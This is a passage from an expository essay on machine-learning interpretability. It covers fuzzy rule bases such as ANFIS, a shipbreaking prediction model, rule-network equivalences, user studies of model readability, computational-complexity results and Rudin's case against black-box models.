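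One of its tests was the Mackey-Glass series, which comes from the equation

dx/dt = 0.2 x(t − 17) / (1 + x(t − 17)^10) − 0.1 x(t)

The resulting curve wanders between about 0.4 and 1.4 and never repeats. The task is to forecast x six steps ahead from its current value and its values 6, 12 and 18 steps ago. Each input has two words, which we can call "small" and "large", and each word has a bell-shaped curve:

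degree = 1 / (1 + |(x − c)/a|^(2b))

Here c is the centre of the bell, a is the distance from the centre at which the degree falls to 0.5, and b sets how steeply it falls. Suppose "small" is centred on 0.4 and "large" on 1.4, with a = 0.5 and b = 2 for both. To keep the arithmetic short, take only two inputs, a current value of 0.7 and an earlier value of 1.1, and two rules with invented formulas:

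| Layer | IF now is small and earlier is large | IF now is small and earlier is small |
|---|---|---|
| 1: degree of each condition | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0.89 and 0.21 |
| 2: product of the degrees | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 3: share of the total | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4: share × the rule's formula | 0.81 × (1.5 × now − 0.5 × earlier) = 0.41 | 0.19 × (now + 0.1) = 0.15 |

The fifth layer adds the two results to get a forecast of 0.56.

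Only the first and fourth layers contain parameters. With four inputs, the first layer has 24 (4 inputs × 2 curves × 3 parameters). The fourth has 80, because there are 2⁴ = 16 rules and each rule's formula has four weights and a constant. Training alternates between the two groups. While the curves stay fixed, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 80 parameters in the formulas, so least squares finds their best values in one calculation. Back-propagation then adjusts the curves slightly. According to Jang and Sun, training would take ten times as long without the least-squares step.

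Training used 500 examples, and testing used the next 500. ANFIS, with 104 parameters in its rules, had an error of 0.007, measured as the root mean square error divided by the standard deviation of the series. An ordinary neural network with about 540 parameters had an error of 0.02, and a sixth-order polynomial had 0.04. ANFIS therefore forecast this series more accurately than the neural network, using about a fifth as many parameters.

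### Whether "small" still means small

MathWorks' *Chaotic Time Series Prediction*, a demonstration of ANFIS on the same series, shows the curves before and after ten passes through the training data. They barely change, because most of the fit comes from adjusting the numbers in the formulas. The words "small" and "large" therefore still describe their curves.

But the words describe only the IF part of each rule. From a rule that begins "IF the current value is small and the value six steps ago is large", a reader learns where the rule matters most. The rule's output there depends on five fitted numbers. Four are weights on successive readings of one series, which tend to move together, so a change in one weight can be offset by changes in the others, as with the two overlapping blood tests. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so all sixteen rules contribute to every forecast. The Mackey-Glass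 equation has only four numbers, and one of them, the delay of 17 steps, is the reason the curve is so irregular, but nobody could find that delay by reading the rules.

Longer training can also make the labels wrong. Jang and Sun used about 500 passes, and back-propagation moves the curves only to reduce the error. If it had widened "small" from a = 0.5 to a = 2, then 1.4, the top of the range, would count as small to degree 0.94, even if the forecasts improved.

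### How fast rules multiply

A full rule base has one rule for every combination of words. With three words for each input, the number of rules is 3 multiplied by itself once for each input:

| Inputs | Rules | Rules that can apply at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 14,348,907 | 32,768 |

The last column applies when every value belongs partly to two neighbouring words, as 170 mg/dl was partly "high" and partly "in range". Reading all 59,049 rules at ten seconds each would take about four weeks of full-time work. The reader still could not work out one output by hand, because up to 1,024 rules could contribute to it. The data also would not support most of the rules. Each training example has one rule that fits it best, so 500 examples can support at most 500 rules in this way.

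### The myth of interpretability

Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, argues that the interpretability of fuzzy rules learned from data is largely a myth. Fuzzy rules got their reputation for interpretability from small models that experts wrote. In Hüllermeier's view, the models that current algorithms learn from data are no more interpretable than any other kind, and often less so.

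Size is one reason. A single rule may be clear, but an accurate model usually needs many, and they interact. This can happen even in a small rule base. Hüllermeier quotes eight rules that an expert wrote for dyeing polyester, which predict the strength of the colour from the dye concentration, the temperature and the time. Two of them are, in plainer words:

- IF the temperature is medium and the concentration is high THEN the colour is strong.
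- IF the temperature is medium, the time is short and the concentration is high THEN the colour is medium.

When the time is short, both rules apply and the model blends them. The expert may have meant the second as an exception to the first, but the model gives neither priority, so someone who reads either rule alone will expect the wrong colour. Three of the twelve combinations of words have no rule. An author can keep eight rules in mind and spot such conflicts and gaps, but a reader who gets several hundred rules from an algorithm is unlikely to.

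The learned curves can also be hard to label. An algorithm shapes them to reduce error on a particular sample, and a few unusual measurements can shift them. A curve may not match any ordinary word, and two people may not agree on what to call it. The designer then has to show users either the curves, which overloads them with technical detail, or words that don't quite fit.

Hüllermeier also stresses that an expert who writes the rules already has the model in mind, while someone who receives learned rules has to work out what they mean. Mauseth could easily explain the controller's dosing matrix partly because it described how a doctor already thought.

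All this stems from the flat structure of a rule base, in which each rule covers one small region and can't represent the independence of two inputs. A Bayesian network can represent it, so ALARM needs only 509 probabilities for 37 variables.

These arguments are convincing about how learned rules can go wrong, but Hüllermeier did not test them on readers. According to the paper, the usual claim that fuzzy rules are interpretable lacks scientific support because interpretability is hard to measure. The same difficulty applies to the claim that learned rules are often harder to understand than other models.

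### Constraints on words and rules

Researchers who design fuzzy systems had already conceded part of the point. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, describe how they took readability for granted until about 1990, then spent a decade pursuing accuracy with algorithms that produced very complicated rules. Since about 2000 they have tried to get both. One approach is to restrict what the algorithm may do:

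| Constraint | What a violation would look like |
|---|---|
| Some value fits each word completely | no temperature is "warm" to a degree above 0.6 |
| A value between two that fit a word also fits it | 20 °C and 30 °C are "warm" but 25 °C is not |
| Words keep their order | the curve for "medium" peaks above the one for "high" |
| Words are distinct | the curves for "medium" and "high" nearly coincide |
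| Every value fits some word well | 150 mg/dl is neither "in range" nor "high" |
| Some rule always applies clearly | the best match in the whole rule base has a degree of 0.2 |

The last violation occurred in Assilian's steam-engine controller, even though an expert had written the rules. A simple check against the usual threshold of 0.5 would have found it.

Alonso and colleagues also recommend short rules, few rules active at once, and at most nine words per input, though three to five is usual. Some constraints conflict. Curves that are far apart are easy to distinguish but leave gaps, so designers often make neighbouring curves cross at degree 0.5, as "in range" and "high" did at 160 mg/dl in the insulin example.

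These restrictions help the words keep their meanings. Requiring the words to stay distinct, for example, would have stopped "small" from widening until it covered the whole range. The restrictions don't reduce the number of rules or ensure that a rule's conclusion makes sense.

### Measuring readability and trading it for accuracy

Researchers need a numerical measure of interpretability to compare models or to let an algorithm search for a readable one. The most popular indices count elements such as the rules or the conditions in them. These counts are objective, but they don't reflect what the labels mean, so swapping "small" and "large" in a rule base would leave its score unchanged.

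A few indices are designed to measure meaning. One, GM3M, compares each curve after tuning with the curve the designer started from. It scores how far the curve has moved, how much its shape has changed and how much of its area still overlaps, then takes the geometric mean of the scores. One bad distortion therefore lowers the result sharply. If two scores are a perfect 1 and the third is 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.46, while an ordinary average would be 0.7. The index assumes that the starting curves were meaningful, which is reasonable if an expert drew them.

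Another index is based on which rules apply at the same time. Its accompanying diagram, the fuzzy inference-gram, shows each rule as a dot and uses lines to join rules that often apply together. A designer could use it to find pairs like the two dyeing rules. Alonso and colleagues report that no index is generally accepted, and they think any measure of meaning will always be partly subjective.

Given a readability index, an algorithm can search for accuracy and readability together. Suppose it finds rule bases with 5, 12 and 40 rules and errors of 9%, 6% and 5%. It keeps all three, because none of them beats another on both counts. It discards one with 15 rules and an error of 7%, since the 12-rule version is both smaller and more accurate. A person then chooses from those that remain, and can see how much accuracy each gain in readability gives up, though only as the chosen index measures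 readability.

A hierarchy, in which one small rule base feeds another, can limit the growth in rules. In the general form Hüllermeier gives, if a function of three inputs can be written as f(x, y, z) = g(x, h(y, z)), two rule bases with two inputs each can replace one with three. With three words per input, that takes 9 + 9 = 18 rules instead of 27. Ten inputs need nine such rule bases in a chain, or 81 rules instead of 59,049. But the function may not split up in this way, and the output of each inner rule base is a new quantity that needs a meaning. Hüllermeier warns that a hierarchy can make interpretability worse, and notes that few people use one in practice.

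### Rules for finding ships about to be scrapped

*Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) describes an attempt to follow this advice. The Dutch transport inspectorate wants to predict which ships owners will soon scrap, so that it can contact the companies before the ships reach a beach in South Asia. Inspectors have to tell a company why they picked it, so the model has to provide reasons.

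A flat rule base for the 15 inputs would need more than 14 million rules. The team instead grouped the inputs by meaning into six small rule bases, for quantities such as length, carrying capacity and propulsion. A final rule base combines their outputs with the ship's age and type, for a total of 507 rules. The team also required the curves for each input to stay in order and cover the whole range. A genetic algorithm set the rules and curves. It kept 40 candidate models and, for up to 200 rounds, combined and randomly altered the better ones.

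For comparison, the team trained a three-level decision tree and a random forest on the same data. About 500 ships a year enter the data, and owners scrap about 50 of them.

| Model | AUC | Ships flagged per year | Scrapped ships caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fuzzy hierarchy | 0.73 | 280 | 40 |
| random forest | 0.96 | 36 | 29 |
| decision tree | 0.85 | 33 | 17 |

The fuzzy model caught the most scrapped ships, and the paper suggests that it may be worthwhile if inspectors have time for 280 ships. But choosing 280 ships at random would catch 28 scrapped ones. The comparison also favours the fuzzy model, because the random forest could flag more ships too. The 50 scrapped ships and 450 others form 22,500 pairs of one scrapped and one unscrapped ship, and the forest's AUC of 0.96 means that it puts only about 900 of them in the wrong order. If it flagged its top 280 ships, every scrapped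 ship it missed would rank below at least 230 unscrapped ones, so it could miss about three and catch about 47. In the pneumonia data, readable models lost almost no accuracy. Here the loss was large, and even the decision tree, with eight rules, ranked the ships better than the fuzzy model did.

The team counts seven rules for each decision, one from each rule base. These are the rules for one ship that all three models correctly identified, slightly shortened:

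- IF overall length is large and length between perpendiculars is medium THEN length is low.
- IF deadweight is large and the container and refrigeration measures don't apply THEN carrying capacity is low.
- IF gross tonnage is large, carrying capacity is medium and length is low THEN size is low.
- IF the ship is a bulk carrier of middle age, size is low and propulsion is medium THEN shipbreaking is high.

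The other three rules concern the engines. A ship with a large overall length gets a "low" length, and one with large tonnage gets a "low" size. The genetic algorithm chose each conclusion to improve the model's score, and nothing required "low" to mean short or small. An inspector would have trouble explaining these rules to a shipping company.

The words also change between layers. Carrying capacity is "low" when the second rule produces it but "medium" when the third rule uses it, and the same happens to two of the engine quantities. This is probably because each rule base blends its rules into one number before passing it on. If the strongest rule gives "low" (0.2, say) to degree 0.5 and another gives "high" (0.8) to degree 0.4, the blend is 0.47, which counts as "medium" in the next rule base. The list shows only the strongest rule at each stage, not the others that contributed to the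 number.

To shorten the explanation, the team used SHAP to drop inputs that hardly mattered for this ship, which left two rules that accounted for 85% of the total contributions. However, the final rule in the shortened version tests the ship's length, while the model tests its size. That rule is a post-hoc explanation, although it looks like one of the model's own rules.

SHAP did help the designers by showing that ship type was the most important input in the fuzzy model but one of the least important in the random forest. Ship type and age go straight into the final rule base, while most other inputs pass through two rule bases first, which may dilute their effect. The way people grouped the inputs may therefore have affected which ones mattered most. The fuzzy model's learned patterns also varied more than the tree's or the forest's when the team retrained the models on different parts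 of the data. In one run, propulsion type affected the fuzzy model's predictions much as it affected the other two models', but in another it did not.

The designers can at least edit the rules. For one type of propulsion, the model's predicted chance of scrapping fell as a ship got older, and the paper points out that someone could find the responsible rule and correct it. The study did not test the rules on inspectors.

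### When a rule is a neuron

A rule base and a neural network can also be the same function written in two ways. One example is the radial basis function network. Each of its neurons has a centre, which is a point in the space of inputs, and responds less the further the input lies from that point:

response = exp(−distance²/σ²)

A radial basis function network averages a set of numbers, one for each neuron, weighted by the neurons' responses. Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that fuzzy systems can behave identically under restrictions they called minor.

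A fuzzy rule might be IF x is about 3 and y is about 5 THEN 10, where "about 3" has the curve exp(−(x − 3)²) and "about 5" has the same curve centred on 5. This rule is interchangeable with a neuron centred on the point (3, 5), with σ = 1 and the number 10 attached to it. For x = 4 and y = 6, each condition holds to degree 0.368, and multiplying them gives 0.135. The input's squared distance from the neuron's centre is 1 + 1 = 2, and exp(−2) is also 0.135.

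Anderson, Lotfi and colleagues (1998), in *Comments on "Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems"*, found that the list of restrictions was incomplete and that the complete list admits only a small range of fuzzy systems. The range is small because rules usually share words. With two inputs and two words for each, there are four rules, and each word's curve appears in two of them. If training shifts the curve for "high", both rules change. In the network, each neuron has its own centre, so training can move one without moving the others. Anderson and colleagues proposed other restrictions that cover many more fuzzy systems.

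A small shared vocabulary is much of what makes a rule base easy to read. After training, a radial basis function network with fifty neurons may have fifty slightly different versions of "about 3". Someone could write it out as fifty rules, but the same words would mean something slightly different in each one.

### An ordinary network as rules

Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black-Boxes?*, did the same for a class of more ordinary networks and concluded that people need no longer see them as black boxes. Suppose a neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a sum s, then applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which also turns log-odds into probabilities. If the inputs are 0.5 and 2 and their weights are 2 and 1, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3 and the output is 0.953.

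To turn this into a rule, apply the logistic function to each weighted input separately, which gives 0.731 for 1 and 0.881 for 2. These numbers lie between 0 and 1, so they can serve as degrees to which two conditions hold. Then combine them with the operator

a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Here ab is 0.644 and (1 − a)(1 − b) is 0.032, so the result is 0.644/0.676 = 0.953, exactly the neuron's output. The two match because the operator multiplies the odds of the two degrees (e¹ × e² = e³), which is the same as adding their log-odds, as in logistic regression.

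If we count a degree of 0.9 as true, the first condition becomes "x1 is greater than about 1.1" and the second "x2 is greater than about 2.2", since the logistic function reaches 0.9 at 2.2. The neuron is now a fuzzy rule with two conditions, and its output weight becomes the THEN part. The translation loses nothing, but the connecting word is strange:

| Two degrees | Fuzzy "and" (the smaller) | Fuzzy "or" (the larger) | The operator |
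|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 and 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| 0.269 and 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Two fairly true conditions give a result truer than either, two fairly false ones give a result falser than either, and opposite ones cancel. No everyday English conjunction combines conditions this way. A reader could learn to think of it as weighing evidence, but with more than a few conditions, the quickest way to find the result is to add up the weighted inputs, as the neuron does.

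The translation is also no shorter than the network. A layer of 512 such neurons with 128 inputs becomes 512 rules with 128 conditions each, or 65,536 conditions. If the network's inputs have no names, neither do the quantities in the conditions. If the network has learned that insulin raises glucose, the rules will contain the same mistake, spread over as many conditions as the network has weights.

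Benítez and colleagues' result is mathematically correct, but it is weak support for calling networks transparent. A rule base that computes the same function as a network, with a rule for every neuron and a condition for every weight, is about as hard to follow as the network, even though it is written in IF-THEN form. The equivalence is at least as much a reason to doubt that fuzzy rules are clear as to doubt that networks are opaque.

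Notation still makes some difference when its words connect the rules to what the reader already knows. Someone could rewrite the four insulin rules as a small network that gives identical doses, but a doctor who saw only the weights would no longer have the words "high" and "rising", which make it easiest to object to a dose. Translating the network back into rules would recover the arithmetic, but someone who knew what the numbers meant would have to supply the words.

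## Tests of the ranking: experiments with people and proofs about difficulty

Most claims about which models are readable come from the people who build them. A few research groups have instead given models to other people and measured what those people could do with them. Computer scientists have also worked out how much computation it takes to answer questions about each kind of model.

### Flat prices and a visible formula

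Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of each flat's features. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. A second kept these weights and added six more inputs.

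The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups saw one of the models with its weights, two saw only a model's predictions, and one had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. Both models gave the same rounded predictions on ordinary flats, so differences between the four groups with a model came from how it was presented. After practising on ten flats, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

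People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and people who saw the eight-input formula were the worst, even though they had the most information. On ordinary flats, people who saw the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people whose eight-input formula was hidden. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model alone made better estimates than people using it, who in turn did better than people without a model.

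One of the last flats was chosen so that the model would overprice it. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, almost as much as the entire floor area. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though those weights included the one that caused the error.

The second experiment, with 750 people, used prices divided by ten to match ordinary American ones, and the pattern was the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer did harm. The fourth had 800 participants, some of whom were told that the trap flats had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without this message, but there was no significant difference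 with it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd features of the flat. The idea that people accept a price more readily when they can see where it comes from fits the results less well, because people who saw the weights did not follow the model more closely on ordinary flats.

The researchers designed the trap by reading the weights and noticing how much bathrooms raised the model's price estimate. A visible formula therefore helped people looking for faults, as the asthma curve did in the pneumonia model, but did not help people estimating a price. The participants were members of the public paid between $1 and $2.50, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms.

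### Trees, weighted sums and small networks

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave each of 1,000 participants a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three neurons in each hidden layer. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. The data were artificial, with two to five inputs named by letters, so nobody could use outside knowledge. The tree appeared as a flow chart, and the other two models as worksheets that led people through the multiplications and additions.

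Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one set of inputs, then had to say what it would be if one input changed slightly. For the regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for new ones.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
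| neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50% in the first two columns and about 25% in the third. If everyone who could not do a task guessed, a score of 77% would mean that 54% could do it, and 64% would mean that 27% could. By the same calculation, about 7% could say how the network would respond to the changed input. These estimates are rough because some wrong answers were slips, but they suggest that most participants could not use a logistic regression with at most five inputs.

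The middle row is surprising given Räz's account of weighted sums. If an input falls by 4 and its weight is 0.2, the sum falls by 0.8, and nothing else needs recalculating. Few people seem to have used this shortcut. The trees may have done better because tracing a new path through one takes no arithmetic.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations, such as additions and comparisons, needed to reach each answer. In one tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and an answer ten levels down took 32. People took longer as the count rose, and for trees they also made more mistakes. Some needed more than 30 minutes for a network. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, but no tree or regression in the study needed that many. The experiment therefore can't show whether people failed because the models were networks or because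 they needed so many operations.

### Tables, trees and rules

Notation affects how well people understand even the models usually called readable. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared tables, trees, ordinary IF-THEN rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions contain weighted sums. The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, according to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016). The students had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, which they also preferred.

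A table, a tree and a list of rules can all express the same decisions, so a ranking of model families is partly a ranking of formats. The tables in the experiment had exactly one entry for each case, so the result may not carry over to fuzzy rules written as a table, where several entries usually apply at once.

Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people 98 questions about trees of different shapes. The best predictor of a question's difficulty was how far down the tree a person had to go to answer it, which mattered more than the number of leaves. This agrees with Slack and colleagues' results for deep answers, and with Lipton's observation that even a huge tree can have a short path for one case.

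### Asking people about fuzzy rules

Tests of fuzzy rules with people have been small and have mostly used specialists. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, asked 25 people at a 2017 conference on fuzzy systems to rank three systems that identify iris flowers from four measurements. The flat system had one rule base, the parallel system had two small rule bases that fed a third, and the serial system had three in a chain.

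| System | Rules (two words per input) | Ranked most interpretable | Rules (three words per input) | Ranked most interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 16 | 20% | 81 | 20% |
| parallel | 12 | 76% | 27 | 72% |
| serial | 12 | 8% | 27 | 16% |

Specialists strongly preferred the parallel system to the serial one, although both had the same number of rules. Counting rules, as many readability indices do, would have given them the same score. The participants only ranked the systems and did not have to use them. The preferred system had four familiar inputs, so the result doesn't resolve Hüllermeier's worry that the quantities passed between rule bases may have no meaning.

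Fernández, Gámez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 26 researchers in fuzzy systems could spot mistakes by a fuzzy decision tree in *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*. The tree assigned beers to eight styles from their colour, bitterness and strength. Half the researchers saw an ordinary explanation, such as that a beer is a porter because of its colour and strength. The other half also saw which of these properties were usual for the style and which were not. This second group caught errors more accurately but took longer. Groups of 13 are too small for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with the flat-price experiment, where telling people that a case was unusual helped them more than showing them the formula.

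Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, built a tool that scores rule bases on several published criteria, then tested those criteria with users. Some criteria captured properties that made a rule base much easier to interpret, but others mattered less than expected. An earlier web poll, reported in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, drew such varied answers that its designers concluded an index must adapt to the problem and the user.

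None of these experiments gave the same people differential equations, a Bayesian network or a fuzzy rule base alongside a neural network. The usual ranking of those families therefore rests on specialists' judgment. A fair test would be hard to design, even for blood glucose. A doctor could use the minimal model to predict glucose after a dose, but could use Mauseth's table only to find the dose. Two groups of doctors would have to answer different questions, so a difference in their scores might come from the questions rather than the models.

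### How hard it is to explain a decision

A proof can compare models without involving people. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how much computation different kinds of model require to answer several questions a person might ask about a decision. They call one kind more interpretable than another with respect to a question if answering it takes less computation.

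Suppose a hospital admits a patient if

2 × low oxygen + over 65 + confused ≥ 3

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no (an invented rule). A patient with low oxygen who is over 65 and not confused scores 3 and is admitted.

A sufficient reason is a set of this patient's input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Low oxygen and age over 65 together are a sufficient reason, because the total is then 3 or 4. Low oxygen alone is not, because the total could be 2. No other single value is enough either, so the smallest sufficient reason has two values.

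To count completions, we fix some inputs and count the ways of filling in the rest that lead to admission. If we fix only low oxygen, the other two inputs can take four combinations, with totals of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and three of these lead to admission. If all four were equally likely, 75% of patients with low oxygen would be admitted.

Anyone can try all eight combinations of three yes/no inputs, but 100 such inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations, so a computer needs a shortcut. Whether a shortcut exists depends on how the model is written.

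For a weighted sum, a computer can use a shortcut to find the smallest sufficient reason. It ranks the patient's values by how strongly they favour the decision: low oxygen (2), age (1) and the absence of confusion (−1). It then takes values from the top until the decision would stay the same even if all the others were unfavourable. Here it stops after low oxygen and age.

A tree has no such shortcut. The path through a tree is always a sufficient reason for its decision, but it may include values that don't matter. For example, a tree for the same rule could test oxygen, then age, then confusion. A confused patient under 65 with low oxygen would go through all three tests before being admitted, even though low oxygen and confusion are enough. In a large tree, finding the shortest reason can be very hard.

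Counting completions is easy in a tree. If oxygen is low, patients over 65 are admitted without a third question, which covers two combinations, and younger patients are admitted if they are confused, which covers one, for a total of three. In a tree with 100 inputs, a branch that ends after five questions covers 2⁹⁵ combinations, but the computer adds only one number for each branch. A weighted sum doesn't divide the combinations into such blocks.

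In the table below, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known method is fast for every model of that kind, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Decision diagrams are trees whose branches can rejoin.

| Question | Decision diagram | Weighted sum with a threshold | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
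| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard | fast | harder still |
| How many completions lead to "yes"? | fast | hard | hard |

Multilayer networks come last or tie for last on every question, which agrees with the usual ranking. Trees and weighted sums have no fixed order, because each beats the other on one question.

The "hard" entry for weighted sums doesn't apply when the weights are small whole numbers, because a computer can then tally how many combinations give each total. For the admission rule, the totals 0 to 4 occur 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 times, so three of the eight combinations reach 3. With 100 inputs worth up to 10 points each, there are at most 1,001 totals to track, so a bank's scorecard is an easy case. For other weights, a computer can still quickly find a close approximation. Barceló and colleagues proved,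 under standard assumptions, that neither method works for multilayer networks in general.

They also found that the smallest change that reverses a network's decision is easier to find with 6 layers than with 36, provided that the network's weights have limited precision and a further unproved assumption holds.

### What the proofs leave out

These results describe the worst cases as models grow. A kind of model counts as hard if some of its members are hard, so we can infer little from the table about any one trained network. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have only about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all. A tree with a million branches counts as "fast" for a computer, but a person couldn't work through it. Barceló and colleagues claim only that their measure can be compared with common opinion, not that it is the right definition of interpretability.

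The proofs and the experiments also concern different tasks. Slack and colleagues asked people to work out a model's output, which a computer does quickly for all three kinds of model. The difference they found between trees and regressions therefore comes from what people find easy, not from the difficulties in the table.

Another weakness is that completions include combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant patient aged 90, so an explanation may have to mention a value only to rule out an impossible patient. *Hard to Explain* (2024) therefore considers only realistic inputs and uses a second model to decide which inputs those are. If the second model is a multilayer network, it largely determines the difficulty, so a readable model such as a tree or a weighted sum can lose its advantage.

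*Even-if Explanations* (2024) adds the question of how much could have changed without altering the decision. In the example, the patient would still have been admitted even if they had been both younger and confused. Answering this question is again fast for weighted sums and decision diagrams and hard for multilayer networks, so the networks' position in the ranking does not depend on the particular questions in the first study.

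### Whether readability costs accuracy

If readable models were always as accurate as opaque ones, there would be little reason to use opaque ones for important decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining an opaque model after training perpetuates bad practice and could cause serious harm, and that researchers should design readable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposed rule that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The survey predicts that this rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes in such decisions.

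The opposing argument is that an accurate model can do more good than a readable one, so banning unreadable models would harm people whom a more accurate forecast would have helped. The strength of this argument depends on how much more accurate the unreadable model is. On tabular data with named variables, the difference is often tiny, as it was for Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia and readmission models.

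The gap was large for the ships about to be scrapped, but even a small decision tree ranked them better than the fuzzy hierarchy, so the hierarchy's design caused much of the gap. Rudin could reasonably ask whether the inspectorate had tried an additive model. The case shows that choosing a readable model can make the ranking worse, but not that every readable model would have done badly.

The rule is also hard to apply, because a hospital or an inspectorate can report which readable models it tried but can hardly prove that no other would have worked. "Similar accuracy" needs a numerical threshold too, and most organisations have too few records to show that a small gap is real, as Cooper and colleagues did with their pneumonia patients. A more practical rule would require a serious attempt with several readable models and a published comparison.

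The flat-price experiments also complicate Rudin's position, because a readable model did not lead ordinary users to better decisions and sometimes led to worse ones. The case for readable models is therefore stronger for people who check a model before anyone uses it, such as the team that found the asthma rule, than for people who have to act on each prediction.

Language and images are different because their raw inputs have no useful meaning individually. The age column in a hospital table always means age, but a pixel may be part of a face in one photograph and part of the sky in the next, so a reader learns nothing from its weight. A weighted sum over words is a little easier to interpret, since each word has a meaning, but it gives "the patient sued the doctor" and "the doctor sued the patient" the same score. A model has to build its own intermediate quantities to tell such sentences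 apart, and researchers struggle to interpret those quantities in neural networks.

Rudin's examples of readable replacements include some in computer vision, and Cammarata's retrained image network suggests its internal quantities can become readable without a larger network. Readability requires much more extra computation in language models such as Gao and colleagues'. A hospital can therefore choose a readable model to predict risk from blood tests, but has no comparable choice for summarising doctors' notes.

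A system could still combine a neural network with an additive model. The network could measure the width of a shadow on an X-ray, which a radiologist can check with a ruler, and the additive model could calculate the patient's risk from that width, age and blood pressure. The reader could then follow the calculation from the measurements to the risk, but not from the image to the width.
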